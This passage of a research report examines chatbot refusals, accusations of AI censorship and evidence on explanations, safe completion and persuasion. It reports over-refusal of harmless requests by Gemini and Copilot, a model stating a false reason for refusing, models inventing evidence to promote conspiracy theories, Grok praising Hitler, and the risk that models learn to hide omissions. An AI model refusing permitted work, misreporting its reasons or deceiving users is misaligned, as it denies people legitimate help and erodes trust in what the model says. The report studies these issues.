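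Refusals probably still give some people a reason to look for an alternative, though the number who act on it depends heavily on how easy and how good the alternative is. Nobody would bother to make an uncensored model if ordinary ones never refused, and demand might have grown even faster if companies had not loosened their rules. In addition, The Future of Free Speech tested political and social controversies, while many people who want uncensored models are interested in sex or hacking, where companies may have loosened their rules less.

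Kireyev's results show that refusals cause some people to stop chatting, but not that those people switch to another model. To show that, researchers would need to follow the same people across several services and know whether they left because of a refusal or because another model was cheaper, more private or better at their work.

### What it costs when people leave

When a user leaves, the developer loses revenue and any chance to protect that user or anyone the user might harm. It can't detect misuse of a model running on someone else's computer or fix the model's faults. Altered models may also encourage dangerous plans. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism center, told NPR that some of these models respond cheerfully to a request for help with a bomb, as if it were a great idea.

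Many of the refusals that drive people away may prevent no harm. If people were equally likely to leave after any ethical refusal, Pasch's figures imply that 70% of those who left would have made requests that OpenAI's moderation program didn't flag as harmful. The true share could be higher, because voters were harsher on refusals of such requests. Refusing fewer harmless requests would keep many of these people without helping anyone make a weapon.

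The fact that some people leave isn't a good argument against refusing dangerous requests. A refusal still stops those who don't know about uncensored models or can't be bothered to install one, much as inconvenience deters people from getting around Chinese censorship. This deterrent is weakening, though, because people give up less quality by leaving than they once did. The *International AI Safety Report*, as reported by WYSU, puts the best open models less than a year behind the leading proprietary ones.

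Uniform rules for all providers would not bring back people who already run their own models. Even removing models from Hugging Face has a limited effect. One account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from the site after 10a Labs collected its data, but other copies were still available elsewhere.

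## Public disputes over AI refusals and their cost to safety work

Most people who dislike a chatbot's limits never install an uncensored model. Since 2024, though, complaints from some of them have led companies to change their products, and politicians have taken up a few of these complaints. These disputes are the most direct evidence on whether safety work loses political support and whether developers loosen safeguards that matter, two of the feared harms. They aren't typical of how people react to refusals, since only unusual cases make the news.

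### Google's historical images

In February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of popes, Vikings or German soldiers of the 1940s, it showed them as women and people of several races. It also declined some requests for pictures of white people but drew people of other races. Critics, including Elon Musk, took this as proof that Google had put its politics ahead of the truth.

Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after introducing the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, blamed two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range would be wrong. Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended, so it refused harmless prompts. Raghavan called the results "embarrassing and wrong". Google brought the feature back for some paying users that August.

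The critics were right that Google was shaping the pictures in a way users couldn't see. But people could easily find out what popes have looked like without Gemini, and the images spread because the mistake was so obvious. A similar adjustment on a less familiar subject would have been much harder to spot, which is a fair reason to worry. Google itself described the refusals as over-refusals, and no safeguard against serious harm was involved, yet the episode was still causing political trouble 17 months later.

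### DeepSeek's two kinds of limits

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its app topped Apple's American download chart. Users soon found that the app wouldn't discuss the 1989 killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square. Some saw it begin an answer and then replace it with an apology. They concluded that somebody was hiding the truth, and the audits of Chinese models described earlier suggest they were right.

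DeepSeek had released the model openly, so other companies could retrain it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version that answered questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Microsoft followed in April with a version that answered political questions and had extra safety training to make it less likely to produce harmful material. A developer can therefore remove political limits while keeping or strengthening the limits on harmful material.

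How much a model refuses is a poor guide to how safe it is. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, reported that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of malicious requests that testers had disguised, compared with 8% for the American models. The center works for a government that wants American models to win, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to bias.

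### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner and protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days.

Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A week later, OpenAI said it would start sending conversations that showed acute distress to a model that reasons for longer before answering. In late September, users noticed that another model was answering some of their messages to GPT-4o, with no notice on the screen. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the model if a user asked.

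People in the #keep4o campaign called the switching patronizing and deceptive, and some called it censorship, though few were looking for a suppressed fact. They had chosen and paid for one product and were getting another. They objected mostly to the legitimacy of the switching, and they had a good case, because users who don't know about a switch have no reason to ask about it.

OpenAI's reason for switching was also good, and this is the dispute in which public anger came closest to a safeguard against serious harm. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health and would now relax most of those restrictions. He said new tools made this safe. OpenAI also had angry customers and growing competition, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the complaints mattered. Despite the complaints,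 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Censorship as a question for Congress

In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He asked for all their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the committee wanted to know how far officials had "coerced or colluded with" AI companies to censor.

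A serious argument for such an inquiry is that if officials threaten a company until its chatbot stops expressing a lawful opinion, that is state censorship, and users have almost no way of finding out. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

However, the 16 companies Jordan wrote to had all signed the Biden administration's voluntary commitments on AI safety, which included testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. Jordan probably used the list of signatories for convenience, and that would explain why Musk's company xAI, which hadn't signed, got no letter. But signing a safety agreement was then in effect enough to bring a company into a censorship investigation.

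Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, explicitly linked AI safety to censorship in June 2025, when he renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used "censorship and regulations" for too long "under the guise of national security". The Biden administration had set up the institute to test advanced models, and it had worked mainly on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not on what chatbots say about politics.

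Britain had also dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute four months earlier, replacing it with "Security". Its government announced that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, so that it could concentrate on the most serious risks. Unlike the American government, it did not accuse the field of censorship.

### The order against "woke AI"

Trump signed an executive order on AI bias in July 2025. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is narrower than the speech. It applies only to models that federal agencies buy, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market.

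The order's examples include Gemini's altered images of popes and Vikings, though it doesn't name Google. It also cites a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. This complaint is about unequal treatment, not concealment. The order doesn't use the words "censorship" or "safety".

The order requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing its model's instructions, specifications or test results. Disclosure is a sensible remedy for a buyer worried about hidden slant, though Brookings has published a commentary questioning what freedom from "ideological dogmas" means in practice.

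In December 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, gave agencies detailed guidance in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must obtain certain basic documents from every supplier, such as its acceptable use policy. If they need more information, they can ask which kinds of output the supplier's safety filters restrict. The guidance does not require suppliers to remove any filters.

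Agencies can also ask whether a supplier has changed a model to comply with another government's rules. This question makes sense after DeepSeek, but it covers a model adjusted to meet European safety law as well as one trained to avoid discussing Tiananmen Square.

On March 6, 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, proposed a contract clause that went much further. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would override the supplier's terms. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government could use an AI system for any lawful purpose, and the system "must not refuse" a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

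| Document | Rule on political slant | Rule on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No built-in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them | None |
| Vought's guidance, December 2025 | The same, written into new contracts | Agencies may ask what the filters restrict |
| GSA's draft clause, March 2026 | No deliberate partisan judgments, with no exception for disclosed ones | No refusals based on the supplier's own policies |

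The draft would not abolish every safeguard. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains that the draft would affect filters and guardrails that go beyond what the law requires. Suppliers wouldn't have to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training might remain. An agency and a supplier could also agree to change the no-refusal rule for a particular order. Suppliers would have seven days to tell the government about any change that materially weakened guardrails affecting the government's lawful use, which suggests that GSA saw some value in those guardrails.

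This rule probably has little to do with fears about hidden truth. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects it to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, in which the company objected to allowing "any lawful" use because it wanted to keep its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government was asking Anthropic to provide a service, not to reveal information it was hiding.

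Supporters of the clause can argue that an elected government, answerable to courts and voters, should decide how to do its lawful work, and that a private company should not have a veto. A defense laboratory may also need help with subjects that a public chatbot rightly avoids. But existing law barely addresses many new uses of AI, so "lawful" uses can include many that legislators never considered. A rule against discretionary refusals would also remove a check on officials who misuse the system.

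### Grok and the meaning of truth-seeking

Musk equated political slant with dishonesty well before the government did. In December 2022 he wrote that the danger of training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. He founded xAI the following year and promised a model that would seek the truth as far as possible. He sees this kind of filtering as the safety problem itself. His view has some merit, because a developer that trains a model to deceive people on one subject may find it harder to keep the model honest on others.

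xAI hasn't always met that standard. In February 2025 users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. That is about as close to a truth-suppressing filter as an American company has come in public. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. Users caught it because xAI let them see Grok's instructions.

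Loosening Grok's limits caused a different problem. In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologized and blamed an update containing old instructions, one of which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualized images of real women without their consent, Musk said the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship". X restricted the image feature within days. The images revealed no suppressed truth, and calling the objection censorship didn't address the women's lack of consent.

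*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) describes a warning from a coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's own, that using Grok breaks the US government's neutrality rules. The coalition pointed to responses containing claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and doubts about the death toll in the Holocaust. The government kept buying Grok and expanding its use, including on a Department of War platform open to more than three million people.

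Hickok takes this as a sign that the administration accepts some kinds of bias. It may also reflect a lack of enforcement, since Hickok reports no penalty against any supplier. Under the guidance, agencies should revise existing contracts only where practicable, and suppliers can evaluate their own models. Complaints about biased answers usually go to the supplier as well.

### Withholding in the open

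Suspicion of concealment usually starts with a refusal that gives no clear reason. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were withholding something and explained why. Although no chatbot was refusing a question, the announcement offers a rare chance to see how the public responds when AI companies are open about keeping a secret.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week before the announcement. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic reported that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist future quantum computers. Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged everyone to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, but a joint statement it issued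 that day with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

In Saturday's joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said that researchers at each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the attack announced on Monday. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines", and had consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

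The White House promoted the statement, and an unnamed official told Caputo and colleagues that bank accounts were safe and nobody needed to hoard food. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, calls the disclosure messy. Neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the flaws weakened them or broke them completely. People online made increasingly dire guesses, including that banks were days away from being exposed. Bitcoin, which relies on a kind of cryptography that might be affected, rose about 3% after the statement and had lost the gain by mid-afternoon, though its price moves for many reasons.

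The Rupture Brief, a small newsletter, warned that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was "becoming the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. This is Harris's worry about control over other people's evidence. It applies more strongly here than to most refusals because, for now, the public has no independent way to check how serious these flaws are.

The companies' silence about the details is weak evidence that the flaws are severe, because naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look even if the flaws were mild. Better evidence comes from their plans to switch to quantum-resistant encryption, which both companies are bringing forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving sooner. This schedule suggests that they take the flaws seriously but, unless they can't move faster, don't expect attackers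 to break their encryption within days.

The statement could have been more open with little harm. The companies acknowledged withholding their methods and timelines, but they didn't explain why they named no algorithm. It also isn't clear why they withheld the exact timelines. The dates might help rivals judge how hard the discovery was, but without them outsiders can't check the claim that both companies reported the flaws promptly.

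Open secrecy of this kind will probably lead to more refusals. The companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards may also block a student's innocent question about encryption, though the student will at least be able to find out why.

### What changed, and what drove it

Companies have loosened their refusals most clearly on political subjects. OpenAI revised its rules, and Meta reported in April 2025 that its new Llama 4 models refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for an earlier model. This is mostly a gain if the refusals served no purpose. OpenAI's promise to relax its mental health restrictions is more worrying, because those restrictions responded to a real danger. No company in these disputes announced that it was dropping its limits on weapons, and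 two tightened their limits on cryptography.

Political support for safety work in Washington has been unsteady. In mid-September, Hallas (2026) reported in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. Two weeks later, Trump and a group of AI executives signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). By December, his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, was calling it critical that AI companies act responsibly. The administration will evidently support restrictions it sees as national security but remains hostile to those it sees as politics.

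Suspicion of concealment explains the reaction to DeepSeek well and the anger at Google in part. It explains much less of what the US government did, which partisan interest explains better. Jordan asked only about the Biden administration, and the executive order names only ideologies that the American right opposes. Democrats are partisan about chatbots too, and each party seems most willing to trust one that embarrasses the other. The Straits Times reports that Senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot and welcomed "a straight answer" when the new America.gov chatbot contradicted Trump about the 2020 election.

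Commercial competition also plays a part in these disputes. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reports critics' claim that large companies are using the safety push to sideline American rivals that favor open models. Kireyev and Vitorino's estimates suggest that uniform rules on refusals could strengthen the largest companies, although this wouldn't prove that the companies intended it. Perplexity and xAI have the opposite incentive, since both could use "uncensored" or "truth-seeking" to stand out from bigger competitors. Both motives make it hard to measure how much the belief that refusals hide the truth harms safety work by itself. A politician or a company can repeat the accusation of censorship without believing it, but the accusation is useful to them only if enough of the public finds it plausible.

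The most lasting damage may be to outside checks on the companies. The former AI Safety Institute has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), as of November 2026 its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A trusted independent body could examine a secret finding and tell the public whether the companies described it fairly. People who already distrust the companies have little reason to accept that assurance from officials who helped decide what to disclose.

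## Which explanations, rules and ways of answering reduce suspicion

To reduce suspicion that its chatbot is hiding something, a company can let the chatbot answer more questions, change what it says when it refuses, or change how the company makes and publishes its rules. The evidence is strongest for answering more questions. In large randomized experiments, people who believed in a cover-up believed in it less after discussing the evidence with a chatbot. Training models to give the safe part of an answer makes them more useful, but nobody seems to have tested whether it reduces suspicion. Research on explanations and fair procedures comes from social media and has mixed results, and hardly anyone has tested how publishing rules affects trust.

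### Answering with evidence

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and what had convinced them of it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100, then talked with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. The model either argued against the theory, responding to the specific evidence they had given, or discussed an unrelated topic. In one study, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among the others, and in another it fell 12.3 points more. People who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial belief, and in the first study the effect had not faded two months later.

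Earlier research gave little reason to expect this. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a 2023 review, found that the most common method, short exercises meant to make people more analytical or more alert to persuasion, usually had small effects. Yet after the conversations, even participants who endorsed nearly all of 15 conspiracy theories on a questionnaire lowered their belief by about 9 points more than similar people who discussed something else. That would not have happened if believers treated every denial as part of the plot.

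These figures come from the original *Science* article, which has since needed correction. In the journal's 2026 *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the effect is still about 20%. Other teams have also found that such conversations work, so the main result seems to hold.

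A chatbot has less evidence to offer when news is breaking, and a cautious company might prefer it to say nothing. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could still reduce belief in the days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants, 472 in the first study and 1,042 in the second, suspected a conspiracy. Talking to a chatbot about it lowered their belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did in both studies, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts.

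Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts than it did in conversations about older theories. It more often stressed how much was still unknown, asked what evidence would change the person's mind, or recommended credible sources. In one reply it distinguished incomplete transparency from a deliberate cover-up, a distinction people miss when they treat a refusal as proof of a cover-up.

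Two months later, after police found a second gunman on Trump's property, Costello and colleagues resurveyed participants from the first study. Those who had discussed their suspicions with the chatbot had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the new incident would be hidden from most people. No other conversation experiment comes as close to measuring belief in concealment. But a similar follow-up to the Kirk study found no effect on beliefs about a later church shooting, so it is uncertain how far the benefit extends to new events.

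*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations addressing each person's own claim of election fraud reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. Its two experiments, run before the 2024 election, included 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Belief fell most among those who had been surest of the fraud.

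None of these experiments included a refusal. A refusal contains no evidence, so it could hardly reduce belief as much as a good answer, but the experiments don't show whether it would leave belief unchanged or strengthen it. They also measured belief in particular conspiracy theories, not opinions of AI companies. And an AI can only use this approach when the answer is safe to give, as with the question about vaccine deaths in VAERS but not a request for a nerve-agent recipe.

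### Whether it matters who is answering

Two experiments suggest that people respond mainly to the evidence in these answers, rather than accepting them because they see a machine as neutral. This matters because suspicion of the company behind the machine could weaken an effect that depended on seeming neutral. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested 955 people. GPT-4o argued against a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, and the researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. The label made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and belief in the other claims fell by 5. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation, also found that the effect survived most changes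 to the format.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. Some debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, knowing it was an AI. Others had the same kind of debate but believed they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Belief in the theory fell nearly twice as much when people thought they were talking to a person.

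| Experiment | Subject | Extra fall in belief compared with an unrelated conversation (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024, first study | Any conspiracy theory | 16.8 |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024, second study | Any conspiracy theory | 12.3 |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | Attempt to kill Trump | 7.0 |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | Assassination of Kirk | 7.5 |
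| Ballot and colleagues, "AI" label | COVID-19 | 7.9 |
| Ballot and colleagues, "human" label | COVID-19 | 13.8 |

Participants who knew they were talking to an AI found it less neutral and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. Perceived neutrality seemed to explain much of the gap, but the researchers measured it only after the debate, when people may have been annoyed at losing. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their own health, and that the public has grown warier of AI. Companies could not pass a chatbot off as a person anyway, since people already suspect them of that kind of deception.

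DiGiuseppe and Robison provide more evidence that perceived neutrality matters. When they warned people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, its corrections of economic misconceptions became 28% less effective. The people who were warned also wrote more and argued more. A fair answer can apparently still persuade someone who suspects the chatbot of taking sides, but less effectively.

### Trust without accuracy

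A chatbot can also win people over with falsehoods, so a fall in suspicion is not always an improvement. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned each person a chatbot that argued for or against it. Three of the four studies used GPT-4o. One used a copy with its safeguards removed, one used the ordinary version, and one used the ordinary version with instructions to use only accurate arguments.

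| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary version | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

In the study without safeguards, people rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. Both chatbots raised people's trust in AI, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot supported the theory and 0.37 when it opposed it. The gap is small, and when all four studies are pooled, trust is slightly higher with the chatbot that argued against the theory. Still, being misled clearly did not lower people's trust in AI. Participants had picked theories they found half plausible, so a chatbot that agreed with them was bound to seem pleasant.

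*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State University study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong. Tools for checking the answers made users more skeptical. A company that judged its remedies only by how much people trusted its chatbot could end up rewarding flattery.

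Telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, with little or no loss in its ability to refute them. Sometimes the model began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. In the fourth study, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always promoted the theory when told to. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Here the model's limits protected the truth, although a user who wanted support for the theory might well have called them censorship.

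People can't easily check a chatbot's claims during a conversation, but later corrections worked. After a second chatbot explained which claims were false, people who had heard the first one argue for a theory believed it less than they had at the start.

### Giving the safe part of an answer

When a full answer would be dangerous, a model can still give part of it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5 and calls safe completion. Older models learned to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either answered or refused, while a model trained with safe completion learns to judge whether its own answer would be safe.

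The older method could make a model look arbitrary. OpenAI's o3 answered a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance, then flatly refused a blunter request for the same information. Anyone who saw both responses had good reason to doubt that the refusal protected anybody.

In safe-completion training, the model first studies examples of three kinds of response. It should answer harmless requests fully, give only general guidance when details would be dangerous, and decline with a short reason and some alternatives when even general guidance would be unsafe. It then practices on many requests, and other models give each response two scores between 0 and 1:

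*reward = helpfulness × safety*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details and suggests a safer way to reach the same goal might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as it safely can. Giving clear reasons for a refusal counts as helpfulness, as does doing what the user asked.

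OpenAI also changed the rule the safety score enforces. Models used to refuse anything that came too close to advice on wrongdoing. Now the test is whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but not give instructions. If the user says they want to hurt someone, it should decline to give even a general description.

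Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in the safety training method, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. They tested the models on about 9,000 requests on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT conversations. In the controlled comparison, safe completion made responses safer when the user's purpose was unclear and kept them about as safe otherwise. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and ambiguous requests and by more than a point, on a scale from 1 to 4, on malicious ones. Part of that last gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score.

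Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's rules, largely agreed. They compared pairs of responses to 2,000 requests related to illegal activity, and found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained ones. When they compared GPT-5 with o3, they found GPT-5 more helpful 56% of the time and o3 more helpful 32% of the time, and rated 90% of GPT-5's responses and 85% of o3's safe, though those two models differ in many other ways.

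GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. In a test of 620 requests related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. At least in OpenAI's own tests, a model could refuse less and become safer at the same time, so companies may be able to respond to complaints without dropping safeguards.

We can only guess whether any of this reduces suspicion, because the reviewers were judging responses to other people's questions and nobody asked them whether the model seemed to be hiding something. In the example that Yuan and colleagues print, GPT-5's response identifies the details it leaves out, gives the reason, and offers help with related tasks. That openness ought to help. But they describe no separate penalty for an answer that is vague without admitting it, and the partially compliant answers that people liked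 in Zheng and colleagues' experiment were vague in exactly this way. A model could learn to please users by hiding its omissions, which would justify the suspicion.

Other researchers want to keep the refusal and improve what comes with it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity as it responds, so that it still declines but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. Users would then still see that a limit applies, which a smooth partial answer may hide.

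### Saying why

Users who get no reason for a refusal often come up with their own. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarize a published article and a report about the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza. Copilot refused, citing "blocked content", and gave details only after more questions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarized the material. El Touny felt the refusal was "less like protection and more like censorship" and would have preferred a warning about graphic material or a plain statement of the reason. One person's experience can't show how others would react, but it shows how a vague reason and an easy comparison with competitors can produce suspicion.

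The best evidence that explanations help comes from Reddit, a network of discussion forums where volunteer moderators remove many posts. In *"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 users within hours of having a post removed. Over a third did not understand why. Those who had received an explanation, or had read the forum's rules, were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again.

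*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined user behavior in a sample of 32 million posts. Users who were told why a post was removed were less likely to have another removed. Explanations from automated programs worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for chatbots. But moderators chose who received explanations, and may have chosen people who were already likely to cooperate.

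In the main experiment on removal notices, linking to the platform's rules made people trust the platform less and think the outcome less fair. Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal removals of offensive posts. They randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm had removed the post, and whether the notice gave no explanation, a link to the rules, or a specific reason. People found removal by an algorithm more transparent than removal by a person, especially when the notice gave no explanation.

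The two sets of results can be reconciled. People who read the rules beforehand know what to expect, while a link sent after a removal just gives them more to read. A chatbot that says only that a request breaks its guidelines probably has the same problem. Naming the actual danger should work better, though researchers would need to test this on refusals. Unlike someone whose post was deleted, a user who is refused an answer has never seen what was withheld, so no explanation can completely remove the doubt about what it contained.

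An explanation also has to be true, because a user who catches a false reason has better evidence of bad faith than one who got no reason. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the flyer against Turkey's president, it cited a rule it didn't follow. A model generates its stated reason the same way it generates the rest of its text, and that reason may be an unreliable account of why it refused. If a separate guardrail blocked the answer, the chatbot may have no information about the decision.

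On dangerous subjects, full explanations carry a risk that they don't on Reddit, because a model that identified the dangerous detail in an answer would also show a would-be attacker which detail mattered. Describing the kind of harm instead, such as the risk of helping somebody make a weapon, gives most honest users what they need. It won't satisfy someone who wants proof that the danger is real, and there may be no safe way to do that.

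### Who makes the rules

Someone who accepts that chatbots need limits may still object to a private company choosing them. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) studied a similar objection to Facebook in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They showed American users decisions about posts and varied who had supposedly made them: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of ordinary users. People saw expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although the researchers had reason to expect juries to do best because they are independent and democratic.

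Whether people agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. Better procedures are therefore a less promising way to fix refusals, because a person whose question has just been refused nearly always disagrees with the decision. Expert panels may also mainly reassure users who already trust experts, rather than those who are suspicious. This would fit the 1975 censorship experiment, in which only a well-liked and apparently expert censor avoided a backlash.

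AI companies have experimented with asking the public to choose a chatbot's principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and was about as capable. On contentious subjects, it tended to recast the matter in positive terms where the other model refused.

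In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their answers with its rulebook. Participants mostly agreed with the existing rules. The company made some changes in response and turned down others.

These exercises show that the public can contribute usable rules. Neither company seems to have tested whether people who didn't take part trust a chatbot more because strangers helped write its rules. The companies also decided whom to ask and which suggestions to adopt, so someone who suspects them of hiding things could reasonably see the consultation as a way to make the companies' preferences look popular.

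### Publishing rules and tests

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and lets anyone copy or adapt it. It sets out whose instructions a model should put first and gives many examples of good and bad responses. Askell and Carlsmith's constitution for Claude relies more on explaining Anthropic's reasons, so that the model can apply them to cases nobody foresaw. On political subjects, both companies want their models to be fair to people with different views and to avoid volunteering opinions.

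Publishing rules lets people catch a company breaking them. Without a published rule against hidden omissions, a user who discovered an omission could only complain that it was unfair. But no study appears to have compared trust between people who have read either document and people who haven't, and very few ordinary users will ever read them. Any effect on the public probably comes through journalists and researchers who read them.

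Candor could increase suspicion at first. A user who read in OpenAI's rulebook that the rules are partly meant to protect the company might become more suspicious, as people did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments when they read that an AI served its developer. That doesn't justify leaving the motive out, because a company that hid it would deserve the suspicion.

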